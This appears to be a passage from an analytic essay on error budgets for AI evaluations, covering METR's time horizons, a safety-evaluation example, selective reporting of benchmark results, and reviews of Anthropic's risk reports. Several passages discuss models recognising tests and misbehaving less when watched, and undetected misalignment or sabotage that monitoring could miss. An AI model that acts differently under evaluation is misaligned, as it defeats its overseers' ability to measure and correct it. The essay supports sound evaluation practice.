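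## Two complete error budgets

A complete budget combines standard errors, biases measured by changing the analysis, and errors that nobody has measured. METR has published enough for outsiders to attempt one for its time horizon, a widely cited measure of capability. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

### How METR computes a time horizon

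METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. If it has no time from a successful attempt, someone estimates the length. The model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

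For each model, METR fits the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of β. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and gives each task a weight of one over the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

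METR's March 2026 analysis puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a shallow curve with a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts 98% success on a one-minute task and still 37% on a 30-hour task, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR therefore has no tasks long enough to show where Opus 4.6 would fail nearly every time, so the far end of the curve depends more on the formula than on data.

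METR computes its interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. The suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families. Each round draws families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, recalculates the weights and refits the curve to estimate the horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

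The interval shows how much the horizon might change with another suite of tasks of the same kind. Most of its width probably comes from variation between tasks, and little from variation between attempts at the same task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, for example, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

METR tested this indirectly when it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, just outside its old interval. Most of the other new estimates stayed within their old intervals, but this is a lenient test because the two suites share most of their tasks. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The bootstrap cannot account for such a change because it only redraws tasks already in the suite.

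### The errors for Claude Opus 4.6

The table sets out METR's main sources of error and whether the published interval covers them.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way; more for Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | Down by up to 35% | No |
| Using private tasks only | Down 40%, from 11h 59m to 7h 11m | Partly |
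| Noise in task lengths | Down by perhaps 30%, with 0 to 60% possible | Some of the scatter, but not the bias |

The shape of the curve matters because the formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which models occasionally fail. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

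METR tried eleven alternative ways of fitting curves to success rates. The one that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit uses the same steepness for every model's curve and puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes. METR's software had also mistakenly penalised steep curves, which inflated the horizons of recent models. Removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

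Removing the public tasks, which are about 15% of the total, changes most models' horizons by only 5–10% but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, including one on which Opus 4.6 always succeeded and Opus 4.5 never had. The drop could be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench.

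All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so removing the public tasks also removes a whole kind of work at which Opus 4.6 seems unusually good. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of contamination. It mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. The bootstrap already reflects some of that, since each round has about a 37% chance of leaving out any given family, but it would not reflect a bias from leaked answers.

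Task lengths are noisy because people work at different speeds and many lengths are estimates. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4. The longest listed lengths are the most likely to be overestimates. A model that solves a 6-hour task listed as 16 hours gets credit for a 16-hour task, which raises the 50% horizon of the strongest models.

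Nobody can remove the noise, so METR added more and measured the effect. It made 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels, refitted the curve to each copy and extended the trend back to zero noise. On the fitted trend, doubling the noise variance raises Opus 4.6's horizon by about 57%, so removing the noise would lower it by 36%. This extrapolation is fragile because the effect of the added noise varied widely between copies, from no change in the horizon to more than doubling it. A cruder check, which capped all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

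### Why the reductions cannot be added

Adding the reductions of 35%, 40% and 30% gives a total of 105%, which would make the time horizon negative. Multiplying makes more sense because the errors are ratios, but it is only correct if each change has the same effect whether or not the others have been made. METR's combined analyses show that this condition does not hold.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
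|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11h 59m |
| Same steepness for every model | 8h 21m |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noise | 7h 38m |
| Same steepness, adjusted for noise | 7h 51m |
| Same steepness, adjusted for noise, private tasks only | 5h 36m |

Multiplying the separate effects of the common steepness and the noise adjustment predicts 5 hours 19 minutes, but making both changes together gives 7 hours 51 minutes. Noisy task lengths are one reason the standard curve is too shallow, and a common steepness already removes much of that distortion, so the two lines in the budget largely describe the same error. When terms overlap, an evaluator should make the changes together and refit, as METR did.

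METR correctly notes that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside the published interval. That does not mean the interval allows for them, because a bias moves the whole interval. If the 36% noise adjustment is right and the relative width stays the same, the interval becomes roughly 3.4 to 42 hours.

METR nevertheless considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and a rough calculation supports this. In natural logarithms, the published interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.64, and a 36% reduction corresponds to a bias of 0.45. The squares are 0.41 and 0.20, so the choice of tasks would account for about two thirds of the mean squared error and the noise bias for about one third.

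### The 16-hour limit and METR's critics

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. The suite then had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks above 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A horizon in this range depends on a few tasks, and most of their lengths are estimates.

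*How to game the METR plot* made a similar complaint about an earlier stage, when only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered and one or two extra successes could raise a horizon considerably. It added that most of those tasks were cybersecurity challenges and machine learning work, which AI companies deliberately train for. One of the main METR researchers behind the method largely accepts this in an essay on its limits. Companies can train on anything a program can grade, so it is hard to build gradable tasks that do not overstate performance on real work.

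The same essay defends using the horizon to track long-term progress. The suite's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so an error that would spoil the estimate for one model has little effect on the trend. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are also somewhat more precise than estimates of a single model's horizon. The author had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

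*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports that division. It carried the uncertainty in human times through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, a bias in the opposite direction from most of those in METR's table. METR had left the failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty.

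The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They confirmed that curves with a common steepness predict better than METR's standard curve, and their own curve, which bends to fit the data, predicted better still.

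A dispute over METR's 80% horizons shows how much an estimate can change when an analyst assigns an error to the wrong line of the budget. According to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, these horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones pull down the success rate. Its estimate for what was probably Opus 4.5 was about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the standard curve already reflects much of this variation, because METR fits it to all tasks of each length, including the hard ones.

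A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. This is probably because the critic's model treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, while the statistician handled timed and estimated tasks separately. The critic agreed that this could explain the gap and had already warned that treating human times as known was a weakness.

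METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers tasks far longer than those in the old suite and some that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons double about every 3.6 months. Models did less well on the judgement tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

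The new tasks address a coverage error that may be much larger than any error in the March table. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style 80% horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's work, and finds the METR-style figures 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived those horizons from another capability index instead of using METR's measurements, so part of the gap may be conversion error. A large gap is still plausible, because METR itself found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Coverage is almost certainly the largest source of error in a claim about work in general, while the choice of tasks is probably the largest in a claim about self-contained software tasks.

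### The safety example

The constructed example has less overlap, because its three random errors come from separate sources. The judge flagged 4.75% of the responses, and correcting for its sensitivity and specificity gave a violation rate of 2.0%. The budget for that estimate follows.

| Source of error | Treated as | Size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge calibration on 200 harmless responses | Random | Standard error 1.36 |
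| Choice of requests and variation between runs | Random | Standard error 0.77 |
| Use of a single prompt wording | Random | Standard error 0.34 |
| Requests missing from the pool | Bias | True rate 0.3 lower to 1.2 higher |
| Test recognition | Bias | True rate 0 to 1.0 higher |
| Contamination | Bias | Not estimated; true rate probably higher |

All the sizes are on the scale of the corrected rate. The sizes for sampling and wording are the earlier standard errors divided by 0.87. Uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity has no line of its own because, with 100 labelled violations, it would add a standard error of only 0.07 points.

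Independent variances add, so the combined standard error is

√(0.77² + 1.36² + 0.34²) = 1.6 points.

Judge calibration contributes 72% of the variance, sampling 23% and wording 5%. The 95% interval is 2.0% ± 3.1 percentage points, cut off at zero because a rate cannot be negative, so it runs from 0% to 5.1%.

The coverage range assumes that the pool lacks 30% of the harmful requests that users send, and that the assistant fails on the missing requests at between half and three times its 2% rate on the covered ones. The overall failure rate is then between 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 1% = 1.7% and the 3.2% calculated earlier. The range for test recognition runs from no effect to the one-point effect calculated earlier for an agent. Both ranges depend on assumptions that the evaluator has yet to check, and neither is a confidence interval.

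### Adding the bias ranges

The cautious method is to add the ends of the bias ranges instead of combining them under the square root. The square-root formula assumes independent random errors, which seldom all reach their extremes in the same direction. Each bias has one true value, and the data give no reason to expect two unknown biases to cancel. Here, correcting for the biases shifts the estimate by between −0.3 and +2.2 points, so the central estimate lies between 1.7% and 4.2%. Extending that range by the 3.1-point margin on each side gives zero to 7.3%.

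An evaluator could instead treat every value in each range as equally likely. The central estimate would then be about 3.0%, with an interval from zero to 6.2%. The interval is narrower only because of this assumption. The assumption is reasonable if earlier evaluations support it, but this example has no earlier evaluations.

Even the wider interval is a simplification, because it holds the shifts fixed in percentage points, whereas the evaluator's assumption about coverage was a ratio. If the true rate on covered requests is 5.1%, test recognition hides another percentage point, and the assistant fails three times as often on the missing requests, the overall rate is 1.6 × 6.1% = 9.8%. Anyone who trusts the ratio more than the fixed shift should recalculate the bias at both ends of the interval.

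The budget also assumes that every run returned a response and that the human labels are right. If the 40 blank responses from the earlier example were still unresolved, they could raise the true rate by up to 2 points, which is more than either bias range allows.

### More labels or more responses

The evaluator could now collect another 2,000 responses (500 new requests, four runs each) or have people label another 2,000 harmless responses to calibrate the judge.

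| Design | Sampling | Calibration | Wording | Combined standard error | Upper end, with the bias ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.77 | 1.36 | 0.34 | 1.6 | 7.3% |
| 2,000 more responses | 0.55 | 1.36 | 0.34 | 1.5 | 7.2% |
| 2,000 more harmless labels | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.9 | 6.0% |

Doubling the size of the evaluation hardly changes the result, because it does not reduce the largest term. The labels cut the combined standard error by about 40%, which leaves sampling as the largest random error. Neither reduces the bias ranges, whose combined width stays at 2.5 points.

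The comparison assumes that the labelled responses come from elsewhere, such as tests of earlier versions, and that the judge has the same specificity on them as on the evaluation's responses. If people can label 2,000 responses, they could instead label the 2,000 in the evaluation and measure the violation rate directly. The standard error would be about 0.5 points, and no correction for the judge would be needed.

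### Double counting and missing lines

The correction has already removed 2.75 points from the flagged rate, so also listing the judge's false alarms as a bias of that size would count the same error twice. For judge error, the budget must include only the uncertainty of the correction, which is the 1.36.

Adding the 3-point spread between judges from the crossed pilot study would be the same mistake. That figure belongs in the budget of an evaluator who uses one uncalibrated judge to represent judges in general. Once the evaluator has used human labels to measure how strict this judge is, the spread among other judges no longer matters. Including it would raise the combined standard error from 1.6 to 3.8 points. The judge's random errors on individual responses don't need a separate line either, because they already contribute to the spread of the flags and so to the sampling error.

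Leaving an unmeasured error out of the total creates the opposite problem, because it has the same effect as setting the error to zero. If the assistant had learned to refuse a fifth of the requests, as in the earlier example, its violation rate on the rest would be 2.5%, not 2.0%. The evaluator does not know whether this happened, so the budget should label the 7.3% as the upper end with contamination ignored, not as an upper limit on the true rate.

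## Spending effort and reporting the result

In the safety example, 2,000 more labels reduced the error far more than 2,000 more responses did. But a human label may cost 40 times as much as a model response, so an evaluator also has to compare prices.

### Error removed per dollar

Survey designers write one formula for the cost of a design and another for its mean squared error, then choose the design with the smallest error they can afford. For n items with K runs each, a simple cost formula is

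cost = n × (c_item + K × c_run),

where c_item is the price of writing and checking an item and c_run is the price of one graded response. Minimising the sampling variance for a fixed cost gives

best K = √[(c_item/c_run) × (σ_run²/σ_item²)].

In the running example, the variance between runs is twice the variance between requests. If a new request costs $5 and a graded response costs 5 cents, the best number of runs per request, K, is √(100 × 2), or about 14. If a request costs no more than a response, the best K is one or two. At the $5 price, using the best K reduces the standard error only slightly. The original 500 requests with four runs each would cost $2,600 and give a standard error of 0.67 points, while 456 requests with 14 runs each would cost the same and give 0.61.

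Choosing which kind of error to reduce matters more. The table applies assumed prices to the safety error budget, whose combined random variance is 2.6 squared percentage points. A label costs $2, and a request of a kind missing from the pool costs $10 because it may span several messages.

| Purchase | Cost | Squared error removed | Removed per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second judge for every response | $100 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
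| 500 labels on harmless responses | $1,000 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 100 requests of the missing kinds | $1,020 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Three more wordings, in rotation | $375 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 200 more requests from the same pool | $1,040 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The second judge is worth adding only if it is as accurate as the first and makes partly different mistakes. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their false alarms on the labelled responses. If both judges made exactly the same mistakes, adding the second would not reduce the error.

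Because returns diminish, the evaluator should make the best purchase and then recalculate before choosing the next one. After the second judge and the first 500 labels, another 500 labels would remove only 0.17, so the next $1,000 should go to the missing kinds of request.

The figure for the missing requests averages over the whole range of possible coverage bias, treating every value as equally likely. Testing these requests removes 1.3 if the assistant fails on them three times as often as on the others, but almost nothing if it fails equally often. The evaluator cannot know which is true before paying for the tests, but the possible gain justifies the price.

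When to stop also depends on the decision that the result will inform. If a developer would release the assistant at any violation rate below 10%, the budget's upper end of 7.3% already meets the limit (ignoring contamination), and more precision probably wouldn't change the decision. If the limit is 5%, even unlimited labels would leave the upper end at 5.9%. Testing the missing kinds of request as well could lower it to about 4.6%, if the assistant violates the rules on 2% of them too.

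### Why coverage gets too little money

An evaluator can double the number of runs by changing one setting, but finding out what a task pool lacks may require usage records, experts and months of work. That effort also earns little visible credit, because reruns narrow the published error bar at once, while adding new kinds of request can reduce the total error but widen the bar.

Published practice fits this explanation. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions. Some benchmarks publish no interval, and several publish intervals that cover only the variation between reruns. About 39% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on convenience samples.

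Formal optimisation can worsen the neglect of coverage if it leaves coverage out. Messing projected the cost and standard error of 360 designs for the safety benchmark AILuminate. In these projections, using fewer items and more judges reduced the standard error by 9% at the same cost, and calls to a model beyond about 1,000 brought only small gains. The projection cannot show the benefit of a better task pool, because its formula has no term for coverage.

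### Reporting the best of several attempts

A developer can add bias after all the measurements are finished by choosing which one to publish. If K attempts have the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the best one will on average exceed the true score by

expected gain = E(K) × σ,

where E(K) is the expected largest value among K draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for 100. The gain grows slowly with the number of attempts but in direct proportion to the noise. Halving the noise therefore limits the gain about as well as cutting the attempts from 27 to 4.

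The number 27 comes from Singh and colleagues (2025), who documented that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the top score. They also found that developers could retract unfavourable scores, and that proprietary developers received 61.4% of the site's data.

Messing resampled 4,676 of the site's matches to estimate how much a developer could gain this way from noise alone. The results are in Elo points, the unit of the site's ratings, and a 45-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of votes.

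| Who decides each match | Gain from the best of 27, in the 4,676 matches | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges with five prompts | 32 | 7 |

Averaging over only the judges or only the prompts gave 46 points. The last column is closer to actual practice, because the median model had 3,464 votes at launch but appeared in only 163 of the 4,676 matches. The 45 points are therefore a poor estimate of what Meta gained. More votes remove most of the noise from human voting, but not the bias from using a single judge and prompt.

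The 27 variants were also different models, and some may really have been better than others. If their true scores vary as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. A developer can estimate the real lead by testing the winner again on fresh data, and can then publish the second score.

In a safety evaluation, the lowest flagged rate is the most attractive result. Suppose a developer tests ten equally safe versions of the assistant, each with an expected flagged rate of 4.75%, and uses new requests and a new wording for each test. With a standard error of 0.74 points, the lowest of the ten rates will average about 3.6%. If all ten versions are tested on the same requests in the same wording, their rates differ only through run noise, and the lowest will average about 4.15%.

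Choosing among grading set-ups can distort results more. Baumann and colleagues (2025), whom Messing cites, studied research that uses language models to label data. They found that someone free to choose the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

### What official guidance asks for

The US guidance on such evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, covers setting objectives, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and appears to still be a draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the first public version came out on January 30, 2026, and NIST took comments until March 31.

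According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST tells evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for each item as well as the average. NIST also warns that prompt format and the task environment may cause random or systematic variation that the statistical analysis misses. The comment asks evaluators to measure that variation by rewording prompts and deliberately introducing faults. It also asks them to report the severity of failures, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database the same.

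The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science goes further in its July 2026 guidance, asking evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, check judges against human grades on a representative sample, and record which settings they tried and discarded. Preregistration, which the glossary calls best practice, here means approving the experiments, and even a draft report, before gaining access to the model. This would make it much harder to choose a favourable result afterwards.

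The International Network's guidance excludes tests of how models tend to behave, adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results, so it leaves out much of what is needed to support a safety claim. The Network also leaves open what an evaluator with little money should do first, and one answer is to rank purchases by how much error they remove.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The International Network notes that the code, in an appendix on safety and security, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the property under test, so contamination and grader error threaten it. External validity means that the result holds outside the test, so coverage error and test recognition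 threaten it. Reproducibility guarantees neither, because a second evaluator who uses the same faulty answer key will get the same wrong score.

### Disclosure rules for polls

The American Association for Public Opinion Research requires its members to disclose who paid for a survey, the exact questions, the population, the source of the sample, the dates, the sample size and the weighting. They must also acknowledge that every survey contains unmeasured error.

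Under the association's rules, a researcher whose sample is not random may publish a measure of precision only with a detailed description of the statistical model behind it. This requirement would change many AI reports, because most AI benchmarks do not draw their items at random. Evaluators would have to explain why a standard error applies to tasks outside the pool.

An evaluator who publishes every item risks contaminating later evaluations, because models may be trained on the items. Pollsters face little of this risk, since few of the next poll's respondents will have studied the questions. A reasonable substitute for full publication is to publish the selection rules and some sample items, and to let an outside auditor inspect the rest.

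### Questions for reading a system card

A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes with the model. A reader can check any score in it with seven questions:

1. What should the number estimate, and for which tasks or users?
2. Where did the items come from, and which kinds are missing?
3. Does the error bar allow for other items, prompts and judges, or only for reruns?
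4. How often does the grader disagree with people, and in which direction?
5. How many versions, set-ups or tests did the developer try before choosing this result?
6. Could the model have seen the items or recognised the test, and how much would that change the score?
7. Could the largest unmeasured error reverse the decision that rests on the score?

The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, described earlier, reports test recognition in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The transcripts come from automated scenarios, not ordinary use, and a judge scores them, so readers need to know how often the judge is wrong. Detecting a true rise of 8 points with 80% probability would take about 580 independent transcripts from each model, and more if several came from the same scenario.

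The largest gap is on the sixth question. If recognition lowered misbehaviour by 2 percentage points in the 43% of scenarios where it occurred, it would bias the overall misbehaviour rate by about 0.9 points, but the bias would be only 0.04 points if the effect were 0.1 points. The card lacks an estimate of this effect, as cheema found, so a reader cannot tell whether the bias is serious.

### An outside review of a low-risk claim

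A developer's claim that risk is low usually rests on many evaluations and on arguments connecting them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

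In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

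The reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters as much as the agreement. If the risk is low because models have limited capability, the conclusion weakens with each more capable model, even if every alignment score stays the same. Errors in the alignment evaluations, which matter less today, would then become decisive.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples missing from the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders who read only that version could have reached a more favourable view.

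A reviewer can also find that the evidence addresses the wrong claim. In an updated review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) objected that the argument about automated research overlooked a large acceleration before full automation, which is a specification error. METR also cited earlier work on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers from surveys like the one involved. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

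Outside review does not remove the need for disclosure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to rely on its judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points to an earlier obstacle: companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify.

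### Whether a full budget costs too much

Many evaluators will object that they don't have the resources for a full error budget, and most surveys go without one too. An evaluator with a week before a model's release has to choose between measuring errors and testing more behaviours, and a well-measured violation rate is little use if nobody tested the agent for sabotage.

The objection holds for full error budgets, but an evaluator seldom needs one to decide what to do next. A small pilot study can often identify the largest random error for less than a dollar in model calls. Even when each agent run costs hundreds of dollars, the evaluator can measure how much judges differ without new runs by having several of them regrade saved transcripts.

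Estimating the errors that a pilot misses, such as gaps in the task pool, requires new items, human labels or access to the developer's records. The evaluator should pay for these when the error could reverse an important decision. If the money runs out, the evaluator can still list the error as "not estimated" and give its likely direction at almost no cost.
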